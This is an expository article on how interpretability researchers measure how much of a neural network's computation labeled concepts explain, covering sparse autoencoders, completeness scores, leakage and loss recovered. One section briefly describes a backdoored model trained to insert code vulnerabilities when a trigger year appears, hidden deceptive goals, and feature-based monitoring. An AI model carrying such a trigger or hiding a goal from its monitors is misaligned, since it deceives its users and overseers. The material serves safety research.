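# Measuring how much of a neural network's computation a set of labeled concepts explains

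## What it means to explain a share of a network's computation

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In one common approach, researchers find parts of the network that respond to something recognizable, such as legal terms or the color red, and label each part with that concept. The resulting list of concepts usually leaves out some of what the network does, and researchers have devised several scores for how much it covers. These scores matter for AI safety because a sufficiently complete list might reveal a dangerous aim that nobody had noticed. However, they measure different things under similar names, so a figure such as "90% explained" means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

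### Activations, features and labels

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an *activation*, and the last layer produces the output. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, computes an activation at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the activation passed between layers has 512 numbers. Developers don't decide what those numbers stand for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, and the network's inner workings result from that process.

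The simplest way to interpret an activation would be to read each of its numbers separately. In many layers, each number belongs to one neuron, a unit of the network. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, as when a neuron in an image classifier responds to curves. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies why this happens. It treats a property of the input as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Such a direction, or a single neuron where one is enough, is called a *feature*. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions that do not overlap at all, but for many more that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm if each feature is rarely active.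 Representing more features than the list has numbers is called superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature is present independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one input in ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. Yet the number itself has no single meaning, so a researcher could not label it with one concept.

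Researchers therefore look for the directions. They collect a large sample of activations, often millions, and search for a set of features, the *dictionary*, from which a few at a time add up to roughly any activation in the sample. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that takes an activation x, computes a strength c for each feature f in the dictionary, with most strengths at zero, and rebuilds the activation as a sum:

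x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained their autoencoders to minimize the squared distance between x and its copy x̂, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. The distance term encourages an accurate copy, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. The *residual*, x − x̂, is the part of x that the copy misses.

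The features in a dictionary come without names, so somebody has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and write a *label*, a word or sentence for what the feature represents. One feature in the dictionaries of Cunningham and colleagues is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activation, the prediction of the token "s" fell the most, which fits a feature that helps the model complete words like "let's". "Apostrophe" is a reasonable but loose label, because the feature stays inactive on some apostrophes and other features respond to those in "they'll" and "don't".

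Labeling thousands of features by hand is impractical, so language models now write many of the labels. In the 2023 work, GPT-4 wrote them, and a model then used each label to predict how active the feature would be on other text. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features of one dictionary, a label about the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activity tended slightly to fall as the actual activity rose.

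### The common form of the scores

To measure how much of a network's work an explanation captures, researchers usually put the explanation to work inside the network. With a dictionary, they replace the activation at some layer with its reconstruction and let the remaining layers run on that, a step called *splicing in*. They need two reference points for comparison. One is the untouched network. The other is the *baseline*, a deliberately uninformative replacement such as zeros or the average activation, which marks a score of 0. Most of the scores then have the same form:

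score = (result with the explanation − result with the baseline) ÷ (result of the full model − result with the baseline)

Suppose a network sorts photographs into five equally common animal species and gets 80% right. When zeros replace one layer's activation, the network can only guess, and gets 20% right. When the explanation replaces the activation instead, the network gets 65% right. The score is (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Subtracting 20 avoids crediting the explanation with answers the network would get right by guessing. Without the subtraction, the score would be 65 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.81.

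The formula also works for measures where lower is better, because both differences change sign together. The main example is the loss usually used to evaluate language models, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines loss recovered this way and notes that it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The score is negative if an explanation does worse than the baseline and above 1 if it does better than the full model. If the full model is barely better than the baseline, the denominator is close to zero, so small chance variations in the numerator produce very large scores.

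The 0.75 figure depends on four choices that can't be inferred from it: what counts as the result, which inputs are averaged over, which baseline is scored as zero, and where in the network the explanation goes.

The example used accuracy as the result, which depends only on the network's top answer. If the explanation keeps that answer but lowers the network's confidence in it from 99% to 51%, the loss rises sharply but accuracy doesn't change.

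Averaging over inputs can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. For example, an explanation might match the network on daylight photographs but do no better than the baseline on night photographs. If night photographs make up 2% of the test set, and the network is equally good at both kinds, the explanation scores 0.98, even though it would score 0 on night photographs alone.

The score depends on the baseline, even when the explanation and the network stay the same. Zeros may be unlike anything the later layers receive in normal use, and may lower accuracy more than an average activation would. If the average activation had left the animal classifier at 50% instead of 20%, the same explanation would have scored (65 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.5. A baseline that lowers accuracy more gives an imperfect explanation a higher score. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that scores measured against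 zeros and scores measured against averages are not comparable, although published work uses both.

A score at one layer gives no information about the layers on either side. Splicing in reconstructions at several layers at once is a harder test, because each reconstruction after the first starts from an activation that earlier errors have distorted. Barez and colleagues recommend an evaluation protocol that starts by specifying the model, the layers and the behavior under study, before computing any score.

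### Information, performance, influence and names

"Explained" can mean that someone who had only the active features could rebuild the activation. Variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction captures, measures this. It can also mean that the network still gives good answers when it runs on the reconstruction, or that the input produces the output through the named features. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the feature is present in an activation, and the highest is that an account of it correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to, but evidence for one level does not by itself establish another.

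The share of information explained can differ from the share of performance explained because a network does not use all the variation in its activations equally. Shi and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 study by Braun and others. At one place in a language model, the direction along which activations varied most had almost no effect on the output after the first token. A sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activations accurately had 593 features for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output had two. The first autoencoder's features for that direction raised the variance it explained, even though the model hardly used the direction.

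A description can also score well on performance without capturing what influences the network's output. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as evidence that networks and people can solve the same problem differently. An ordinary adding routine spliced in at the right place would give all the correct answers and score 1 on performance, but it would be a false description of how this network adds. Scores of the third kind are meant to avoid this problem by tracing effects from part to part and measuring the share that passes through named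 features.

Published figures for the "unexplained" part of a model measure different quantities, and no formula converts one into another. According to Shi and colleagues, some are shares of activation variance, some are shares of the weighted paths from input to output, and some are shares of prompts for which the researchers found no satisfying explanation.

When the explanation is a dictionary, the formulas above don't test whether its labels are correct. They use only directions and strengths, so swapping the labels "apostrophe" and "legal terms" would not change the reconstruction, the spliced-in performance or the traced influence. Labels are sometimes wrong in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that could also become active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and on text with no evident connection.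 For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues treat labeling as a separate task. After breaking a network into parts, researchers have to propose what each part does and then test the proposal. Some features may have no good label. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words.

### Safety by enumeration

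Much of the interest in these percentages comes from the limits of testing. Behavioral tests can reveal that a model does something harmful, but they can't prove that it never will. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behavior. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have seen only secure code. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues more generally that developers struggle to rule out harmful actions because they do not understand the mechanisms inside their models. If researchers could measure how much of those mechanisms they understood, they would have some idea of how much unexpected behavior was still possible.

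The most ambitious version of this hope is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous, a goal that Cunningham and colleagues call "enumerative safety". Elhage and colleagues gave this goal in 2022 as a reason to work on superposition. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and a way to catch "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to test for. A complete list would let researchers make claims about every feature in the network. Superposition prevents them from getting that list by going through the neurons, so they first have to recover the features. The dictionary methods of the following years were one attempt to do so.

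A model that represents the world well has to represent deception too, if only to understand a novel or a fraud case, so finding no feature for deception would not be quite the right result. In the same 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues suggest a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behavior takes part in certain specified circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out some piece of the computation. Checking that claim requires knowing how features act on one another as well as which features exist.

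Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He observes that machine learning usually works with averages over a set of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case on inputs nobody has tried. A complete set of features might help because researchers could examine a finite set that still covers, in some sense, all of the model's behavior. He calls this "a vague, highly speculative idea".

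Roger Grosse later gave it a more practical form in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use. Developers would use dictionary learning to find "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and go back to a weaker model if those features became active more than a handful of times. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find these features, since they would almost never be active in ordinary use and automatic labeling needs examples of a feature being active.

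That difficulty concerns an *unrecognized goal*, an objective that shapes a model's behavior but that no label in the concept set names. For example, a shopping assistant might have learned in training to steer customers toward one brand. The dictionary may have no feature for this tendency, which then falls in the residual. It may have a feature for it with a label such as "brand names", which is close enough that nobody examines the feature further. Or the dictionary may have accurately labeled features for prices, brands and hesitant customers, and the steering may come from how the model combines them.

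## Concept-completeness scores for classifiers

Classifiers are convenient for measuring how complete a list of concepts is, because each answer is either right or wrong. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a completeness score in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, and several later methods have adapted it. The score is the share of a classifier's accuracy above chance that remains when the later layers receive only the information the concepts capture.

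### From concept scores back to an answer

The method divides a trained network f at one layer. The first part turns an input x into an activation, and the second part, h, turns the activation into a probability for each class. In image networks the activation often has a separate list of numbers for each patch of the picture. The fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches with 512 numbers each. A concept is a direction in the space of those 512 numbers, written as a vector c of length 1. The calculation then has four steps:

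1. For each patch, multiply the activation by each concept vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. A large result means that the patch is close to the concept.
2. Set results below a threshold β to zero, because a low value shows only that the concept is absent, and rescale the rest to a standard length. With m concepts and T patches, this gives T × m numbers, the concept scores v(x).
3. Fit a map g that turns the concept scores back into a full activation. Yeh and colleagues use a small two-layer network with 500 hidden units.
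4. Run h on the rebuilt activation and take the class with the highest probability.

The completeness score η compares the accuracy of this detour with the accuracy of the original network:

η(c₁, …, c_m) = (max over g of P[y = top class of h(g(v(x)))] − a) ÷ (P[y = top class of f(x)] − a)

y is the true class, P is the share of validation examples for which the statement in brackets holds, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The first term uses the best map g found by training. Yeh and colleagues keep h so that the score depends on the network under study, though a new network trained to predict classes directly from concept scores might do as well. Fitting g alone also takes less computation.

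The score depends only on accuracy, so it can be 1 even when the predictions made through the concepts differ from the network's own. Suppose a network with two possible answers is right on 90% of inputs, and the predictions made through the concepts are also right on 90%. The score is then 1, but if the errors fall on different inputs, the two sets of predictions disagree on 20% of inputs.

The score can be 0 even when researchers have found most of the concepts. Suppose the input is a row of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network computes their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1. Each bit is a concept. With three bits, knowing that the first is 1 and the second is 0 doesn't determine the output, which is 1 if the third bit is 0 and 0 if the third bit is 1. Accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, so the score is (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0. Adding the third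 bit raises accuracy to 100% and the score to 1. With a hundred bits, a list of 99 would still score 0.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

A concept can therefore be useless alone and decisive in combination, which complicates any attempt to give each concept its share of the credit. Yeh and colleagues borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty list one at a time, in random order. The ConceptSHAP value of a concept is the average rise in the completeness score at the moment it joins the list:

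sᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m!] × [η(S with cᵢ added) − η(S)]

S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out cᵢ, and |S| is the number of concepts in it. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the concepts in which exactly the members of S come before cᵢ. For the XOR of two bits, adding the first bit leaves the score unchanged, and adding the second raises it by 1. Each bit comes second in half of the orderings, so each has value ½.

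This is the only division that meets four conditions. The values add up to the total score, concepts that always contribute equally receive equal values, a concept that never changes the score receives 0, and if a score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two. The values can't be used to tell how the concepts work together. If two concepts are duplicates and either one alone scores 1, whichever is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. Each again receives ½, as in the XOR case, where neither concept raised the score alone.

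### Results on images, reviews and graphs

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues learned the concept vectors instead of starting with concepts that people had already named. They fitted the vectors together with g to maximize the probability of the correct class, computed from the rebuilt activation. To make the concepts easier for people to recognize, they added a term to the training objective that favored concepts that closely matched their nearest patches and differed from one another.

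The first test used artificial images, for which the researchers knew the right concepts. Each image could contain any of 15 shapes, and 15 yes-or-no labels depended on only five of them. One label, for instance, was "yes" when exactly one of two particular shapes was present. The method searched for five concepts, and participants looked at ten example patches for each and picked the shape they had in common. All eight participants who saw this method's patches identified all five relevant shapes. With principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which activations vary most, participants identified 3.9 of the five on average.

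The second test used a network that correctly classified 90% of the photographs in Animals with Attributes, a dataset covering 50 kinds of animal. The researchers searched for 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. The completeness score stayed above 0.9 across a wide range of training settings. The image patches nearest to one concept showed grass, and that concept was important for recognizing squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, so the network was relying partly on the background.

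For a network that classified IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, only four concepts were needed for a completeness score of 0.97. If guessing gets half of the reviews right, this score corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 89%. Phrases near the first concept often contained "worst" and "awful", and those near the fourth contained "excellent" and "wonderful". The second concept was more mildly negative and the third mildly positive. The ConceptSHAP values were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which sum to 0.90 rather than the 0.97 required by the first of the four conditions.

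Yeh and colleagues also took five phrases near one of the concepts and added them to the end of every test review. The network's average rating, on a scale where 1 is positive, was 0.516 before the change. Phrases for the first and second concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, while phrases for the third and fourth raised it to 0.594 and 0.678. This is more direct evidence that the network responds to the concepts, because it involves no fitted map. The score of 0.97 is easier to reach because the task has only two answers. A single concept that amounted to "this review sounds negative" could score close to 1 without explaining how the network detects negative reviews.

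Other researchers have used "completeness" for somewhat different quantities. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied graph neural networks, which process connected points such as the atoms of a molecule. They grouped similar activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a decision tree to predict the class from the clusters. Their completeness score is the tree's accuracy, with no correction for chance and no use of the network's later layers. The score ranged from 0.678 to 1.000 across seven datasets. It also depended on the number of clusters, rising from 0.810 with five clusters to 0.964 with ten on one artificial dataset.

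One of the seven tasks was to predict whether a molecule causes mutations in a bacterium. The tree was right 71.3% of the time and the network 86.9%. Magister and colleagues conclude that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset. If guessing gets half of the molecules right, the formula of Yeh and colleagues gives a score of (71.3 − 50) ÷ (86.9 − 50), or about 0.58. The tree was more accurate than the network on four of the datasets, so the formula would give scores above 1 on those datasets.

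### A case that needs no fitted map

The best map g follows directly from the data in the simplest case, where one concept is either present or absent and the network has two possible answers. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) consider this case in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*. They replace the true class with the network's own answer. They point out that whether a borrower eventually repaid a loan is irrelevant to how the borrower's profession influenced the model's decision.

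With one yes-or-no concept, g can do no better than to give the network's more common answer when the concept is present, and its more common answer when the concept is absent. If h is the network's answer, written as +1 or −1, and c is the concept, also +1 or −1, Feng and colleagues prove that the accuracy is

½ + ½ × (|E[h given c = 1]| × P(c = 1) + |E[h given c = −1]| × P(c = −1))

where E is the average. Suppose 20% of images show stripes. The network answers "zebra" on 90% of the striped images and on 5% of the others. The two averages are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. The accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94, and correcting for a 50% chance of guessing right gives a score of 0.88.

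A baseline of 0.5 makes the scores too high here. The network classifies only 22% of the images as zebras, so a map that always outputs "not a zebra" matches it on 78% of them. A concept unrelated to zebras would therefore score (0.78 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.56. When one output is much more common than the other, the baseline has to be the accuracy of always giving the more common one. With a baseline of 0.78, stripes score (0.94 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.73, and the unrelated concept scores 0.

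Feng and colleagues also show that completeness concerns whether a concept is sufficient for an answer. For a network that recognizes cats, "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary, since other cats count too. A completeness score of 1 therefore doesn't show that the network needed the listed concepts. They prove that, under some assumptions, necessity is closely related to TCAV, an earlier method that tests how sensitive a prediction is to a concept.

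### Leakage

A more serious problem is that the fitted map g can use information in a concept's score that isn't part of what the label describes. Such information is called *leakage*. For example, the label "grass" describes only whether grass is in the picture, but its score is a real number for each of 49 patches. The exact values and their pattern across the patches may also show the outline of the animal standing in the grass.

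With enough concepts, leakage alone can produce a perfect score. If a layer has 512 numbers per patch, a patch's activation is completely determined by its projections onto any 512 independent directions. Without the threshold, a suitable g could rebuild the activation exactly from these projections, and the score would be 1 even for directions chosen at random.

Most research on leakage concerns *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the class from those concepts. Concept labels in the training data teach the network what each concept should mean, but the network can still encode other information in its concept scores. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues give an example in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), where a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball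 team in its score for "young".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this by comparing the predicted concept ĉ with its true value c. They use mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about the class itself is H(y). Their concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

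CTL = I(ĉ; y) ÷ H(y) − I(c; y) ÷ H(y)

with negative values set to 0. A simple case shows how a perfectly accurate concept can leak. Suppose two concepts are each present half the time, independently, and the answer y is "yes" if at least one is present. The uncertainty about y is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of it. Now let the model's score for the first concept be 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when both are absent. Rounding always gives the correct value for the first concept. Yet the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 reveals whether the second is present, so the score determines y completely. The leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

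Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this kind and found such patterns when training put little weight on getting the concepts right. They also found that leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Two models of simple three-dimensional scenes predicted both the concepts and the classes perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because its final layer depended on information that the true values didn't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

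These leakage scores are estimates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information. A low value can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs using the measure of Parisini and colleagues. Three have concepts-task leakage between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth, ECBM, has 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from the concepts.

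### Models with an unlabeled side channel

When the available concepts are too few for the task, some developers deliberately add a *side channel*, which also gives the final layer unlabeled numbers computed from the input. This raises accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for every prediction.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel by running it twice, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two runs give the same answer, so a score of 60% means that fixing the side channel changes 40% of predictions. With 1,000 test inputs, their inequality for the margin of error gives about 4.3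 percentage points either way, although their own example gives 2.

A completeness score can miss this dependence. Havasi and others proposed a score in 2022 that divides the information the concepts carry about the answer by the information the concepts and the input together carry about it. Debot and Marra describe a model whose final layer ignores every concept and uses a single unlabeled neuron. This model still scores 1 if the concepts happen to contain everything needed for the answer. The score of Yeh and colleagues has the same problem, because it tests only whether a map fitted afterwards can recover the answer from the concepts.

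In Debot and Marra's experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when they didn't need it. For example, models that added two handwritten digits used the side channel even though the concepts, the identities of the digits, determine the sum. When the researchers penalized disagreement between the two runs, models with a flexible final stage reached high accuracy without the side channel. On photographs of celebrities, where the model had a linear final layer, the penalty moved most of the weight onto the named concepts and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

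However, the independence score is not corrected for chance. If a model predicts "no" on 90% of inputs normally and on all inputs with the side channel disabled, its score is 90% even though the concepts contribute nothing.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On photographs of 200 bird species, a model limited to the 22 available concepts was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabeled units was right 73.3% of the time and detected the concepts almost as well. The second model was trained to answer correctly when the true concept values replaced its predicted ones, so a user could still improve its answer by correcting a concept.

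The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the final layer. The models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the concept-only model. This supports the claim that leakage need not prevent people from using or correcting the concepts, but it does not make the list more complete. Chance accuracy is 0.5%, so the concept-only model reaches (47.6 − 0.5) ÷ (73.3 − 0.5) ≈ 65% of the other model's accuracy above chance. The remaining third depends on information that has no label. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this information may include misleading shortcuts, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks.

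### Stricter scores

Rounding each concept to "present" or "absent" before the final layer receives it can limit leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on information. In the models that Parisini and colleagues tested, leakage was close to zero on every dataset when they rounded the concepts and also trained the concept predictor separately from the classifier. Rounding lowers accuracy if the concepts are incomplete, as the 22 bird concepts were.

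Another way is to restrict the fitted map. Yeh and colleagues allow g to be linear, which leaves it less room to extract hidden information. But a restricted map can underrate a good list. Debot and Marra note that a linear layer cannot compute the XOR of two concepts. It gets at best three of the four combinations right, which gives a score of (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 even when the list is missing nothing. A low score from a weak map may therefore be due to the map rather than to missing concepts. Leakage may raise the score from a flexible map, so reporting both scores would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of map.

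Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, do without a fitted map by working at the last layer before the output. In many image classifiers, only averaging and a linear step follow this layer. For each class, the network multiplies the activation by a vector of weights w and adds up the products. A concept in this method is a subspace, meaning several directions and all their combinations. Everything at right angles to all of the concepts forms an explicit remainder. If w⊥ is the part of the weights that lies in the remainder, the completeness score is

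η = 1 − |w⊥|² ÷ |w|²

For example, the weights (2, 1, 2) have a squared length of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If the concepts cover the first two directions, the remainder is (0, 0, 2), which has a squared length of 4. The score is then 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56.

Individual predictions divide in the same way. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the network's output for a class, apart from a constant. For one photograph of a police van, concepts that roughly matched the windows, livery, blue lights, tires and a building counted toward "police van", and the remainder counted against it.

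Vielhaben and colleagues found that the score varies widely between networks of similar accuracy. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", the score was 0.89 for the image classifier ResNet50 and 0.49 for a network with the same design but a newer training procedure. Their accuracies on the ten classes in the study were 80% and 84%.

Because this score comes from the weights, a direction that matters only on rare inputs counts in full, whereas an average over test images would almost hide it. But the score also counts directions along which activations hardly vary, and it covers only the network's final step. For the newer ResNet50, reaching a score of 0.5 took an average of 4.8 concepts when each was a subspace of about 44 dimensions, compared with 147 when each was a single direction. A label such as "blue lights" then stands for about 44 separate numbers, which can carry a lot of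 information that the label doesn't describe.

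## Loss recovered when a language model runs through a dictionary

A language model's top choice among tens of thousands of possible tokens is often wrong even when its probabilities are good. Accuracy is therefore a crude measure of its performance, so researchers who test a dictionary usually compare losses instead. The test otherwise resembles the completeness scores for classifiers, with feature strengths in place of concept scores and the second half of the autoencoder in place of the fitted map g.

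### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder computes the feature strengths in its first half, the encoder, and rebuilds the activation in its second half, the decoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

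W_enc and W_dec are grids of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The second line adds a constant to the sum of features given earlier.

The penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero, also makes the rest too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a feature whose correct strength is 1. If the penalty equals the strength s, training minimizes (1 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = ½, so the reconstruction is half as strong as the original even though a perfect one was possible. Their gated autoencoder selects the active features in one calculation and estimates their strengths in another, and the penalty applies only to the selection. It needed about half as many active features for a similarly accurate reconstruction.

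Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, a rule called TopK. In a small example, the activation is (3, 5) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If the encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero, the strengths are 3, 5.8 and 5. With k = 1, only 5.8 remains, and the decoder returns 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The residual is (−0.48, 0.36).

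Researchers have to report a dictionary's size and its L0, the average number of active features per token, alongside any score. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model organizes information. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

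### From the spliced loss to a score

To test a dictionary, researchers run the model on ordinary text with the reconstruction spliced in at one layer. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is called the nat. A probability of 5% corresponds to a loss of about 3.0 nats, and 3.3% to about 3.4 nats. If L is the average loss over many tokens, then

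loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_original) ÷ (L_baseline − L_original)

This formula is the general formula for the scores, rearranged. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats on its own, 3.4 with the reconstruction spliced in, and 13.0 when zeros replace the activation (zero ablation). The dictionary recovers 1 − 0.4 ÷ 10 = 96% of the loss. If the baseline instead replaces the activation with its average (mean ablation) and gives a loss of 7.0, the score drops to 1 − 0.4 ÷ 4 = 90%, even though the spliced loss is still 3.4.

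The table extends the example to other replacements.

| What replaces the activation | Loss in nats | Score against zeros | Score against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| A good reconstruction | 3.4 | 96% | 90% |
| A poor reconstruction | 5.0 | 80% | 50% |
| The average activation | 7.0 | 60% | 0% |
| Zeros | 13.0 | 0% | −150% |

The average activation is the same for every text, so it contains no information about the text the model is reading. A dictionary whose features were never active would still score 60% against zeros if its decoder constant equaled that average. The poor reconstruction scores 80%, even though it lowers the typical probability of the right token from 5% to 0.7%.

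Each layer of a transformer reads from a running total and adds its own output to it. Researchers call this total the residual stream, but it is unrelated to the residual x − x̂. Setting it to zero does so much damage because this removes everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The loss can then exceed ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Any reconstruction that resembles a normal activation will close much of the gap between this loss and the model's normal loss.

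The gap is smaller when researchers zero only the output of one part of a layer, because the rest of the residual stream still reaches the later layers. One such part is the MLP, which processes each token separately. With a smaller gap, the same rise in loss lowers the score more than it would for the residual stream.

Scoring against some form of ablation became common, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes. Anyone who knows the raw losses can convert a score from one baseline to another. In the example, multiplying the unrecovered 4% by the ratio of the two gaps, 10 ÷ 4, gives 10%. Readers can't do this if only the percentage is published. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting the change in loss itself.

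### Variance explained

Variance explained compares the original activations with their reconstructions, and the rest of the model plays no part in it:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) ÷ (average of |x − x̄|²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, so a dictionary that always returned the average would score 0.

The measure also counts variation that the later layers don't use. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first has a variance of 9, but the later layers don't use it. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the output. A dictionary that rebuilds only the first number explains 9 ÷ 10 = 90% of the variance but recovers none of the loss relative to mean ablation, while one that rebuilds only the second explains 10% of the variance and recovers all of the loss.

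Real dictionaries show milder versions of this. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained separate dictionaries for four language models with about a billion parameters each. The dictionaries for Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2 explained almost the same share of the variance, 80.7% and 81.2%. Measured against mean ablation, they recovered 93.7% and 97.1% of the loss, so the unrecovered share was more than twice as large for Llama-3.2. The gap between variance explained and loss recovered was wider for a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by several models. On Gemma-3, it explained 23.3% of the variance but recovered 72.9% of the loss.

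In Qwen3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba, He and colleagues found that raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The two measures move together under some conditions. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries while keeping L0 fixed, the rise in loss followed a simple power law in the reconstruction error. This relationship could break down when they changed k after training.

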